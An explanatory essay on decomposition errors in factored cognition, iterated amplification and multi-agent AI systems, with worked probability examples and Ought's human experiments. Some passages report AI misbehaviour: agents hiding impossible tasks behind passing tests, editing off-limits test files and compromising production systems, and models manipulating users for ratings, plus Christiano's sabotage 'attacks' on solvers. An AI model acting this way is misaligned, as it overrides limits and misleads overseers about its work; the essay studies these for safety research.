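# Decomposition errors that no solver of an individual subtask can detect

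## What is a decomposition error?

A decomposition error is a mistake in dividing a large problem into smaller ones. People can solve every smaller problem correctly and still get the large one wrong, because the smaller problems together are not equivalent to the original. Engineers and managers have long dealt with such errors. They matter in AI safety because several proposals for controlling advanced AI involve dividing hard questions among many people or AI systems, each of which sees only a small piece.

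One example comes from the French railways, which had ordered 341 new regional trains, in 2014. Associated Press (2015) reported that engineers measured the trains and checked them against the latest specifications but forgot to measure the actual distance between the tracks and the platforms. Nearly 1,300 stations were a few centimetres too narrow, and the repair would cost 50 million euros.

SNCF, which ran the trains, shared the work with RFF, which had managed the tracks since the state divided the network in 1997. According to Rail UK's *France’s next-generation regional trains too wide for platforms*, the platform data for the order did not account for stations more than 30 years old, and both organisations blamed their separation. The Independent reported that SNCF complained RFF had failed to point out how many older platforms could not take the new trains.

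That complaint raises the fair objection that somebody may just have done a job badly. Whether RFF did depends on what its job was. If RFF had to supply the current platform standard, it did so, and the fault lies in a plan with no step for checking old stations. If RFF had to supply the dimensions of every platform on the trains' routes, it made an ordinary mistake. The press accounts do not settle which job it had. Many failures are ambiguous in this way, so it helps to define some terms.

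### Terms

The root question, Q, is the whole problem before anyone divides it. A split (or decomposition) is a set of subtasks q₁, …, qₙ together with a rule R for combining their answers. A solver is the person or AI system that works on one subtask. Recombination applies R to the solvers' answers to produce an answer to Q.

Write c(q) for the correct answer to a question q. A split is sound if

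R(c(q₁), …, c(qₙ)) = c(Q),

which says that correct answers to all the subtasks, once recombined, give a correct answer to the root question. A decomposition error is a fault that makes a split unsound. An execution error is a wrong answer to a well-chosen subtask.

The equation has to hold whatever the facts turn out to be. A plan with no step for old platforms will produce good trains in a country where every station is new, but it is still unsound because it would have missed any old stations. Better solvers do not help, because the left side of the equation already assumes that every solver is right.

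Large problems usually need several rounds of division, in which subtasks are themselves split. The result is a tree, and the first division is the top-level split. If every lower split is sound and every solver at the bottom is right, each qᵢ at the top receives its correct answer, and the tree returns R(c(q₁), …, c(qₙ)). That can still be the wrong answer to Q if the top-level split is unsound.

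For some root questions, "correct" needs a looser reading. For example, which of two public transit designs is better depends partly on what the city's residents value, so the correct answer is something like the one they would endorse if they had time to weigh everything relevant.

### Kinds of decomposition error

The transit question comes from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), a paper on training AI systems for tasks too hard for a person to judge. They suggest splitting the question into three subtasks: comparing how useful the designs are, comparing what they cost, and searching each design for risks. A person then weighs the answers. Such a split can go wrong in at least five ways.

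- A subtask is missing: the planners compare usefulness and cost, nobody searches for risks, and the winning design floods every winter.
- The rule for recombination is wrong: the planners choose the design that wins on most criteria, although it loses on cost by more than the city can borrow.
- The split leaves out a dependency between subtasks: one solver forecasts passenger numbers for a train every five minutes while another estimates running costs for a train every fifteen.
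- All the subtasks share a false premise: every solver works from a forecast in which the eastern suburbs double in size, and the suburbs stay as they are.
- A subtask measures a stand-in for what the planners wanted: they want the design that will serve residents best over decades, and they ask which one scores higher in a passenger survey.

Christiano and colleagues worry about the last kind in particular. User-reported satisfaction may track long-term benefit well enough until an AI system starts to optimise for it. The system may then learn to maintain the appearance of benefit or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

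These kinds of error overlap. In the French case, a subtask was missing (measuring the old platforms), but one could equally say that everyone shared a false premise (that the specification described the stations). The list is more useful as a checklist than as a classification that assigns each error to only one kind.

Safety engineers know the third kind well. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out that accidents can come from components that each work correctly but interact unsafely. Their example of a good split is air traffic control, whose designers divided it into sectors and flight phases that barely affect one another, limited the handoffs between them, and kept enough distance between aircraft that a controller's mistake can be corrected in time. The paper credits the system's safety to this deliberate separation.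 Those designers could change the system they were dividing, whereas someone dividing a research question mostly has to accept the dependencies that exist.

### Where the question arose in AI safety

Alignment research looks for ways to build AI systems that try to do what people want (Paul Christiano, interview on the podcast AXRP, 2021). AI laboratories want AI agents to do much of this research because many agents can work at once, around the clock, and because human researchers alone may not keep pace with the systems they have to make safe.

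Interest in splitting tasks predates these agents and arose from a problem in training. People usually teach a model by demonstrating a task or by judging the model's attempts. Christiano and colleagues argue that this fails for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, because nobody can demonstrate them well or tell a good attempt from a bad one. They hoped that people could still divide such a task into pieces small enough to judge.

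Factored cognition is the study of whether hard thinking can be done this way, by many solvers who each see only a small, self-contained piece. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, took the name for its main project and later tried the idea out with human participants. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment about which questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer, first alone and then with help. During those 15 minutes, you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also get 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers arrive at once. Each copy has 100 copies of its own, and so on. The question is what you would still be unable to answer.

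Christiano had described the limit of this process in 2016 under the name HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers each query exactly as that person would if they had the machine. So the person consults copies of themselves, who consult further copies, without end. Christiano offered HCH as a precise way to define a person's considered judgement, but acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

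Such a tree quickly becomes too large to run. If each person delegates to 100 copies, the third level down has a million people. Iterated amplification is a way to get the tree's answers without building it. Christiano and colleagues describe it with a human expert H and a model X.

1. H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion that would help. X answers it. After a fixed number of such exchanges, H reads the subanswers and writes an answer A to Q.
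2. A second model learns to imitate H's part, meaning the choice of subquestions and the combining of subanswers. It then stands in for H, whose time is expensive, and produces most of the training data.
3. X learns to give the answer A directly when it sees Q.
4. The cycle continues with the improved X, whose better subanswers allow better answers to harder questions.

At the start, X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone. X first learns the simple answers that H can give unaided, then the slightly harder ones that H can build from those. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that developers may also train systems to find good subquestions and combine the answers, so H need not do the splitting forever.

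Training in this scheme uses no outside measure of a good answer; the goal is defined only by how H divides questions and combines the answers. If H divides a question badly, no score drops, and X learns to reproduce the bad answer. The trained model generally does not follow the steps of the decomposition, so a reviewer has no subtasks to check after training. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the model is free to find ways of treating a problem as a whole that work better than dividing it. But its training targets are still the answers produced by decomposition.

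They also require much less of a split than soundness does. X can improve as long as the subanswers help at all. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy alone, X has something to learn from. A split that is unsound in the sense above can easily meet this standard. This is reasonable for a training method with many rounds, but whether it is safe depends on whether later rounds correct the early errors or build on them, and meeting the standard does not guarantee either. The paper argues from the example of human organisations, which often outperform individuals, and leaves a convincing demonstration on real tasks to future work.

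### Why proponents wanted solvers who do not know the big picture

An update from Ought describes its solvers as "individual agents who don't know the big picture". Ought chose this design for several reasons.

One reason was the need for training data. A model can learn to deliberate only from a record of deliberation, and most human thinking leaves no such record. Ought knew of only one concrete way to get one, which was to have people do their thinking through explicit actions in narrow contexts. If a solver sees one question for a few minutes and then leaves, everything that went into the answer is either written down or small enough for a model to imitate.

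Another reason to decompose tasks was supervision. Ought's later tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, contrasts systems that developers train on final results with systems built from steps that people can understand and check directly. Small tasks make the second kind possible. Decomposition was also meant to help with material too large for anyone to hold in mind at once, since a person may be able to divide a question about it without reading all of it.

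The most elaborate argument, in Christiano's *Universality and security amplification*, concerns security. He uses "attack" to mean a message that makes a solver stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Adding more copies of the solver does not help, because the same argument will work on all of them. He proposes breaking every query into pieces too simple to carry an attack.

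To define "simple", Christiano imagines a random procedure that picks each query Q with probability μ(Q). The complexity of Q is k(Q) = −log μ(Q), so rare queries count as complex. Half of the time, the procedure picks another query and then takes one of its N subqueries. The probability of a subquery Q′ is therefore at least the sum of the probabilities of all the queries that could produce it, divided by 2N. So Q′ is simpler than its parent Q as long as Q accounts for less than 1/(2N) of that sum. With 16 subqueries per query, the threshold is 1/32, and each subquery must lose about five bits of information about which query it came from. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ such queries would contain no attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He was also sure that this was not yet the right definition of complexity.

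The condition is that a solver must not be able to guess the larger question from its piece. The security argument depends on this, so relaxing the condition to let solvers comment on how the question was split removes some of the protection.

Christiano acknowledged that dividing a task can make the result worse. A person who knows French translates a sentence partly by a feel for the whole, which they cannot break into parts. If no translator may see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and he proposed to accept that and go on dividing. A more worrying case arises when the group asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions look harmless, and honest solvers may answer each of them well. Together, however, they lead the group to optimise single-mindedly for a description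 that may differ from what the user wants, and the group no longer acts as the user's cooperative assistant. Christiano did not think that the person dividing the task could prevent this through good sense alone. That person would need to understand which kinds of optimisation cause the trouble, which he regarded as an open theoretical problem.

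## Why can the solver of one subtask not see that the split is wrong?

A solver who sees only one piece of a problem has nothing to compare it with. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) gives an example from an AI search system. A main agent breaks a question into sub-queries and sends each to a sub-agent, which starts with only that sub-query, searches a copy of Wikipedia and returns a short report. One question asked for the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. The main agent should have asked who his father was, and then who his father's mother was. A small model acting as the main agent asked who his mother was instead. The sub-agent correctly answered Anne Livingstone, the main agent then asked about her parents, and the system's final answer was Helenor Hay instead of Margaret Montgomerie.

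Every lookup was right. The sub-agents would have received the same sub-queries if someone had asked for the earl's maternal grandmother, and those sub-queries would have been correct for that question. The sub-agents could not tell which of the two questions had been asked, so they could not know that the split was wrong.

### The argument

Let a situation s be everything that matters to the case: the root question, the split and the facts of the world. Solver i's view in that situation, vᵢ(s), is its subtask qᵢ together with any documents, instructions and search results that it gets to see. Now take two situations, s and s′, such that

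- the split is sound in s and unsound in s′, and
- vᵢ(s) = vᵢ(s′) for every solver i.

A solver's actions can depend only on its view and possibly some randomness. If it raises an alarm with probability p in s′, it also raises one with probability p in s, so the alarm does not help distinguish the two. A solver could catch every bad split by always objecting, but it would then object to every good one too.

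This holds however able the solver is. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), a paper on networks of computers, defines an agent as knowing a fact if it is true in every situation that would give the agent the same view. By that definition, a solver knows that its split is unsound only if no sound split could have given it the same view. The definition ignores computing power, so an agent counts as knowing whatever follows from its view, even if it could never work it out. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that this is too generous for real computers, but it makes a negative result stronger, because if an unlimited reasoner cannot tell s from s′, no real solver can.

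Such pairs of situations are easy to find when subtasks are self-contained. Cai and colleagues require every sub-query to make sense without the main agent's notes. A question that makes sense by itself is nearly always a reasonable step towards answering some larger question, but the solver cannot see whether that larger question is the root question.

The solver may still have good reason for a general suspicion. If one in five of a planner's splits is unsound, the solver should think there is a 20% chance that this one is, and its subtask gives it no reason to revise that figure. In practice, what a solver sees under an unsound split rarely matches exactly what it would see under a sound one. If a certain kind of subtask turns up three times as often in unsound splits as in sound ones, a solver that receives it should raise the 20% to about 43%. The strict argument therefore describes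 a limiting case, and for a real system the question is how much a typical solver's view depends on whether the split is sound.

### Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time

A planner can also choose sensible subtasks but combine the answers wrongly. Suppose a company protects a computer system with two safeguards and wants to know how often an attack gets past both. The planner asks one solver for the failure rate of the first safeguard and another for the failure rate of the second, then multiplies the answers. Both solvers correctly report 10%, so the planner concludes that 1% of attacks get through.

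Multiplying works if the failures are independent, meaning that an attack which gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other attack to get past the other. Take 1,000 attacks, of which each safeguard misses 100:

| Attacks that both safeguards miss | True joint failure rate | Planner's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |

The two solvers report the same thing in every row. The separate rates limit the joint rate without fixing it. If A and B are the events that an attack gets past the first and the second safeguard, then

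max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The upper limit holds because any attack that gets past both safeguards also gets past each one. The lower limit is above zero only when the two groups of attacks are so large that they must overlap. If each safeguard misses 10% of attacks, the joint rate can be anything from 0 to 10%.

More careful solvers would not narrow this range. Even if they established that each rate is 10.00%, the planner's answer could still be too low by a factor of ten. Adding a third safeguard with the same failure rate raises that possible error to a factor of 100, because multiplying the rates gives 0.1% while the upper limit stays at 10%.

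The split is unsound in all three rows, because a sound split has to work whatever the facts are. It gives the right answer in the middle row by luck, and the solvers cannot tell that row from the others. The planner could have made the split sound without adding a solver, by asking the second solver what share of the attacks that get past the first safeguard also get past the second. Multiplying that share by the first safeguard's failure rate always gives the joint rate. The same care is necessary when one flaw could undermine several pieces of evidence that an AI system is safe.

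### How much better solvers can help

Assuming that nobody slips up when combining the answers, the chance of a correct result is

P(success) = P(sound) × P(all solvers right | sound) + P(unsound) × P(correct result | unsound).

If an unsound split always gives a wrong result, the second term disappears. The chance that all solvers are right cannot exceed 1, so

P(success) ≤ P(sound).

Suppose a split has an 80% chance of being sound and consists of 100 independent subtasks, and each subtask's solver is right 99.9% of the time. All 100 answers are right with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so the project succeeds about 72% of the time. Perfect solvers would raise this only to 80%, and having several solvers vote on each subtask could not raise it further. If the planner instead raised the chance of a sound split to 90% and kept the original solvers, the project would succeed about 81%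 of the time.

Improving the planner helps more in this example because the solvers are already so good. If each solver is right 99% of the time, all 100 are right only 37% of the time, and with an 80% chance of a sound split, success falls to 29%. A perfect planner would then raise it to 37%, whereas perfect solvers would raise it to 80%. A bad split and at least one solver error are equally likely at about 22 subtasks if each solver is right 99% of the time, and at about 223 if each is right 99.9% of the time. Whether the split usually limits results therefore depends on how good the planners and solvers are, and the ceiling is not evidence that it does.

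The 72% figure also depends on the solvers' errors being independent, the same assumption that misled the planner in the safeguards example. If the errors never coincide, all 100 solvers are right 90% of the time, and if they always coincide, all 100 are right 99.9% of the time. Success can therefore be anywhere from 72% to just under 80%. The ceiling holds whether or not the errors are independent.

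The 80% ceiling assumes that unsound splits always fail, which is often too strict. A planner who forgets to have anyone check two transit designs for risks will still choose correctly if neither design is risky. If a quarter of unsound splits give the right result, the ceiling rises to 85%.

For a tree with several rounds of division, the relevant figure is the chance that every split is sound. If each of eleven splits is independently sound 98% of the time, that chance is about 80%. This calculation treats the top-level split like the other ten, so giving it special attention requires a further reason, such as that it is harder to get right or that a mistake there spoils more of the work.

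### What solvers could learn by comparing notes

Solvers who talk to each other can find some errors that none of them could find alone. Halpern and Moses call a fact "distributed knowledge" in a group if someone with all the members' combined knowledge would know it. If one member knows that the bridge is closed and another knows that the only route to town crosses it, the group has distributed knowledge that nobody can reach the town, although neither member knows this.

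The idea helps to separate three grades of visibility.

- An error is hidden from each solver alone if, for every solver, some sound split would have produced the same view. It can be a different sound split for each of them.
- The error shows when solvers compare notes if no single sound split would have produced all of their views at once.
- If a single sound split would have produced all the views, comparing notes does not help, and the error is visible only to someone who holds the root question.

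The last two grades are hidden from each solver alone, but they differ in what it takes to find them. The two transit solvers who assumed different timetables would notice the problem if they compared answers, because each timetable is reasonable alone but no single timetable fits both answers. The sub-agents looking up the earl's relatives could share all their information and still find nothing wrong, because their sub-queries fit together as a search for his maternal grandmother.

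The safeguards example can fall into either grade, depending on what the solvers kept. If they tested the same 1,000 attacks and recorded which ones got through, they could compare their lists and count the attacks that got through both safeguards. If they kept only the two rates, they could not work out that number by sharing them. Someone who knew the root question could still notice that multiplying the rates assumes independence, but would need another test to learn the true joint rate.

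Programmers often encounter errors that appear only when separately written pieces of code are combined. *The Specification Gap* (2026) describes a case in which one AI agent stores records as a list while another expects a dictionary with an ID for each record. Each agent's code is correct under its own assumption, but the combined program fails. In the paper's experiment, agents wrote different methods of the same class, working from more or less detailed versions of the specification. Their merged code worked 58.2% of the time with the most detailed version and 24.6% with the least detailed. A single agent that wrote the whole class did better at every level of detail, by 25 to 39 percentage points across two models. Even the most detailed specification was therefore not a full substitute for having one agent see all the pieces.

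Letting solvers talk to each other is often not enough either. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave groups of AI agents decisions in which the facts shared by all the agents supported a wrong option. The facts supporting the right option were spread among the agents, who did not know that their information differed. In one task, one agent knows that a river is just below the level of a bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out the town across the bridge.

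Across 15 models and 65 tasks, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents who had all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The agents could use a fact once someone had mentioned it. They mostly failed to ask what others might know, and settled on what they already knew in common. Human groups had similar trouble on three of the tasks, where 38.5% chose correctly after discussion, compared with 60.4% of people with all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that people also spend much more of a discussion on facts everybody has than on facts only one person has.

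The comparison probably makes the single agents look better than they are. GPT-4.1 generated 57 of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that it usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved without them. The tasks tested whether agents pool facts, and nobody asked the agents to look for a bad split. The models are much weaker than those of late 2026, although neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. Simple rules for the discussion helped substantially, which suggests that much of this failure is avoidable.

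Solvers cannot reliably discover a missing subtask by discussing their work with each other. *Dittany* (2026), on repairing systems of several AI agents, notes that all the agents may complete their assigned work while part of the user's request remains unresolved. Someone has to compare the finished work with the request to notice the gap. A false premise that all the solvers share is even harder to find, because comparing their answers will only show them that they agree. Even someone who knows the root question may need to check the premise against outside evidence.

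A model can also miss an error when it has enough information to spot it. In the search for the earl's grandmother, a separate model wrote the final answer. It had received the original question and all the sub-queries and reports, which were enough to reveal the mistake, but the final answer was still wrong.

### Older theories of dividing systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon asked which systems people can divide safely. He observed that many complex systems consist of parts whose internal connections are much stronger than their connections to one another, and he called these systems "nearly decomposable". Each part behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods it depends on them only in aggregate, for example through their average behavior.

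His illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within a room are almost equally warm, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

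Suppose each room in a building has its own solver. A solver can forecast its room's temperature for this evening without considering the rest of the building, but to forecast next week's it must know how warm the other rooms are on average. The same split therefore works for one root question and fails for the other, although the solver starts from the same thermometer readings in both cases.

Simon also suggested why a planner might overlook connections between the parts. People tend to store information about complex things as an outline. An outline has room for the relations among the main parts and the relations inside each part, but it has no place for a link between a detail in one part and a detail in another, so that link is easily lost. He thought that important systems without such a hierarchy might largely escape our understanding. He left open whether we understand the world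 because it is hierarchical or whether it looks hierarchical because we miss everything that is not. If we do miss such links, a split can look clean to its planner because the planner has overlooked the links that make it wrong.

Paul Cilliers, who wrote an introduction to a reprint of Simon (1962), found near-decomposability "a little optimistic". He argued that the links that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. A planner therefore cannot assume that a weak link will have a small effect.

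The classic treatment for software is Parnas (1972), *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, which compares two ways of dividing a program that makes an index. The program takes lines of text, produces every version of each line that can be made by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and lists all the versions alphabetically. Most programmers would divide it by processing step: reading the input, shifting the words, sorting and printing. Parnas preferred to have each module hide a design decision from the others. For example, only one module depends on how the lines are stored, and the others call it to get words and characters. Changing how the lines are stored would then mean changing every module in the conventional version but only one in his.

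Both versions work, and Parnas pointed out that the finished programs could even be identical. He was comparing how easy the programs are to change and understand, so his conventional split is inconvenient but not unsound. His work is still relevant to decomposition errors because he observed that someone must make the decisions that affect several modules before separate work on the modules can start. The programmer of a single module is given those decisions and has little basis for judging them.

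The other reason is that a good split deliberately hides information from the people working on each part. Parnas designed the sorting module so that its users could not detect when the sorting happened, which left its programmer free to change the timing. Hiding information this way is useful as long as what passes between the modules is right. Parnas later found that he had got one such detail wrong. He had specified the order of the shifted lines, which the other modules did not need, and so had unnecessarily ruled out some good designs. A programmer following that specification would have had no reason to object to it.

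### When a solver can tell

The argument fails if no sound split could have given the solver the same view. This can happen when the solver knows the root question. For example, a sub-agent that knows the user wants a paternal grandmother can ask why it is looking for the earl's mother. But the root question is often not enough. A solver estimating the cost of a transit design may know that the city wants to choose the better of two designs, but it still can't tell whether anyone is looking for risks. To know that, it also needs the list of subtasks, and to find a mistake in how the planner combines the answers, it needs the rule for combining them.

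A solver can also notice that its inputs contradict each other. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a system that looks for conflicts between the description of a programming task and the tests the finished code must pass. When it reports a conflict, it supports the finding either with a computer-checkable proof in the language Lean or by running a specification it has generated. A solver can treat such a conflict as evidence of a planning mistake without knowing the root question. But the method assumes that the description is right and the tests are suspect, so it will miss a task whose description and tests agree on the wrong goal.

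Sometimes the subtask is impossible. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) gives an example from a system that constructs programs to match given inputs and outputs. One model proposes an intermediate result, and a solver looks for a single operation that produces it. The proposed result required a 1 at the start of a list to stay 1 and a 1 at the end to become 16. An operation that changes equal numbers in the same way cannot do this, and the operations that select or reorder numbers cannot produce a 16 that was not already in the list. No operation in the language fits, so the solver has conclusive evidence that the subtask is bad.

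Failing to find a solution is much weaker evidence. On another task in the same paper, the system failed even though every intermediate result was achievable. A solver may give up because its subtask is impossible or because it isn't good enough to solve it.

A solver that finds its subtask impossible also has to say so. According to *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), an agent with an impossible task may report the problem or hide the failure behind tests that pass. The paper cites a case in which agents with impossible tasks looked for workarounds and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a major AI platform. After the incident, Zhang (2026) studied this choice in *The Troy Moment*, using software repairs that no correct change to the code could complete because a test demanded something incompatible. The agents could stop, ask for help, keep trying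 or edit the test file, which was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash differed clearly in how they handled the conflict. Whether an impossible subtask leads anyone to reconsider the split therefore depends partly on which model receives it.

### What today's AI agents can see

Many AI agents see much more than one isolated question. SpecGuard gives one of its agents 120 turns of command-line access to a task's codebase, and in some of Zhang's experiments three agents shared a message board. An agent that can read the rest of a project may work out what its subtask is for and what the other agents are doing. The argument from identical views then no longer applies, and whether a bad split is detected depends on the agent's ability, whether it thinks to look, and whether it reports what it finds. More capable models could do better at this, but greater capability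 would not help if the views really were identical.

If the solvers catch half of all unsound splits and the planner repairs those, the ceiling in the earlier example also rises, from 80% to 90%. False alarms reduce this benefit. If each of 100 solvers independently objects to 1% of sound splits, 63% of sound splits will receive at least one objection, and somebody has to check which objections are justified.

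Showing solvers more also gives up some of the intended benefits of isolating them. Cai and colleagues keep contexts separate so that an agent's context does not fill up with passages that matter only to other sub-queries. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) has a model answer each subquestion without seeing the original question, which is expected to make its reasoning less biased. Showing solvers more also weakens the protection that Christiano hoped to get from solvers who cannot guess the larger question.

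## What did experiments with people find?

Finding out whether bad splits or bad solvers do more damage takes data, because the answer depends on how often each occurs. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran four series of experiments in which people worked on problems in pieces. It called the early ones exploratory and did not offer them as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. They are still useful because Ought published many details about what went wrong, some of which help show whether the splits were to blame.

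### Relay: ten minutes per programmer

In Relay, which ran in the autumn of 2018, a programmer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then handed the code and a shared document of notes to someone new. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems require some mathematical insight and a short program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ought reported that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, solving four of them in about 47 hours of total work.

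The players solved only four of the 40 problems, but most problems received little work. The average problem got seven ten-minute turns, or 70 minutes, while a player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. Fifteen problems got fewer than five turns. Many chains therefore stopped before using the time one person might need, even without counting the time spent reading other people's notes. The scoring was also strict. One problem counted as unsolved because the players' answer, after 13 turns, was off by 0.00000001.

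The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on a problem about counting numbers with certain patterns of digits. Their program recorded which digits each number contained, and one line wrongly marked the first digit as absent. The bug was still there when the last player left, and it probably contributed to the failure. This was an execution error, because the players needed that piece of code and somebody wrote it incorrectly. Relay players did come to recommend writing tests, but leaving out a subtask that tests for solvers' mistakes does not make a split unsound, because soundness assumes that every solver is right.

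Relay players could all read the original problem, so they had the information to notice a bad plan, unlike the search agents who looked up the wrong grandmother. But they often had no time to use it. One player remembered opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and sometimes spending a whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress on self-contained jobs, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which took ten minutes and required no understanding of the rest of the problem.

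Ought found it hard to tell how many failures were due to decomposition, because the players' skill varied so much. Some players could not have solved the problems alone even with unlimited time. Players also needed several attempts to learn that they should leave things in good order for the next person instead of getting as far as they could themselves.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, predicted some of this before anybody played. He guessed that the relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would alone to solve one hard problem, which meant more than 1,500 players. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, but perhaps only because the fifth player would ignore the earlier notes and solve it alone.

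### Mosaic: reading comprehension in pieces

Mosaic, another of Ought's web applications, made participants organise their work as a tree, whereas Relay let players organise it however they liked. A Mosaic participant saw one question in a "workspace" and could pass subquestions to other participants, who worked in their own workspaces. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 people each, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants usually had 90 seconds per workspace.

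A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Since a session lasted an hour, the participants finished few of the questions they started. The low number of answers is therefore weak evidence of whether their splits were good. Ought was confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

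The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limiting how much text could go into and out of each workspace, for example to 400 characters. It also introduced "oracles", participants with unlimited time and full background information who could answer a subquestion directly. Oracles took the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition could work, and the other participants worked on the more interesting ones. This saves a lot of time, but it should also make success rates in such experiments lower than they would be for a typical question.

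Ought could also have used oracles to test a split almost directly. If oracles correctly answer every subquestion immediately below the root question and the final answer is still wrong, either the top-level split or the person who combined the answers must be at fault. A second person could then combine the same answers to find out which. Ought's progress reports do not describe such a test.

For some problems, people already know a sound way to split them into subtasks. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a question-answering system that could evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. The system stored people's answers to each small question and reused them. After people had worked through two short expressions, it could evaluate every other expression without their help. Two examples were enough because the rules of the lambda calculus determine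 what the small questions should be, whereas nobody has such rules for working out what a writer meant by a passage.

### Factored evaluation: judging answers without reading the text

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces. One reason was the size of the trees of subtasks. Another was that checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a finished Sudoku. If an expert or an AI system can already produce good answers, people don't need to reproduce them by decomposition, but they still need to distinguish them from bad ones.

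A typical root question was what a reviewer on the music website Pitchfork thought of an album. A judge could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it offered different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to convince the judge of a plausible wrong answer. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing.

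Each of those questions also received two answers, one honest and one malicious, and a different judge had to choose between them under the same rules. A branch ended only when a judge chose without asking further questions. If the first judge and the six judges below all asked as many questions as they were allowed, the tree would have 6 + 36 = 42 subquestions after two levels. One real tree reached 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, with 22 participants, and had no answer at the root after more than two months.

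Ought then let the two experts agree on a single path through the tree, with each side conceding the rest. This made it possible to finish, but the result now depended on the experts picking the path that contained their actual disagreement.

In this experiment, the judge split the task by choosing what to ask. Ought had hoped that judges would discover good ways to do this once they had rules, feedback and a reason to win, but they mostly discovered tricks that worked for music reviews. Ought's employees also struggled to devise strategies that would generalise. One proposal was to divide each answer into separate claims and demand evidence for each. Another was to ask the experts which procedure the judge should use, and follow it. Ought thought these and other proposals contained useful ideas but none was sufficient, and it acknowledged that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation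 worked reliably.

Those difficulties are the 2019 report's best support for the view that splitting limited the results. But they are not specific to the top-level split, since judges were meant to use the same strategy at every level. The report also describes participants misreading texts and choosing wrong answers by accident. To protect against these mistakes, Ought started giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote.

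Ought also tried to measure splitting more directly, though with a language model. It trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on estimation questions that people had already divided. For the number of cells in a tiny frog, the human split was the frog's volume divided by the volume of one cell. The model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. This measures how well the model imitated people. A different split may be equally sound, such as dividing the frog's mass by the average mass of a cell.

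### Arguments of one to five steps

The last of the four series had the clearest design. Ought (2020) had a participant, whom it called the expert, read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built the best case for the claim from short quotations, whether or not it was true. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case.

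Each claim came in three versions. The first had no supporting argument. In the second, quotations supported the claim directly. In the third, quotations supported several subclaims, which supported the main claim, giving an average of 4.2 steps to check. A judge saw one step without the review or the rest of the argument. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

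| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting everything would have been right about 51% of the time, so the improvement is modest. These figures also overstate the accuracy, because Ought chose the passing mark for each version after seeing the data. It chose the marks that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. For the longest version, a step passed if nearly all its ratings were above 23%. Under another reasonable rule, which passed a step if roughly three quarters of the judges rated it above 50%, accuracy fell to 59%.

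The results were so sensitive because judges disagreed widely. Given the same claim and evidence, some thought the claim was almost certainly true and others thought it was almost certainly false. Judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average ratings were mostly above 50% even for claims that the experts had written to be false.

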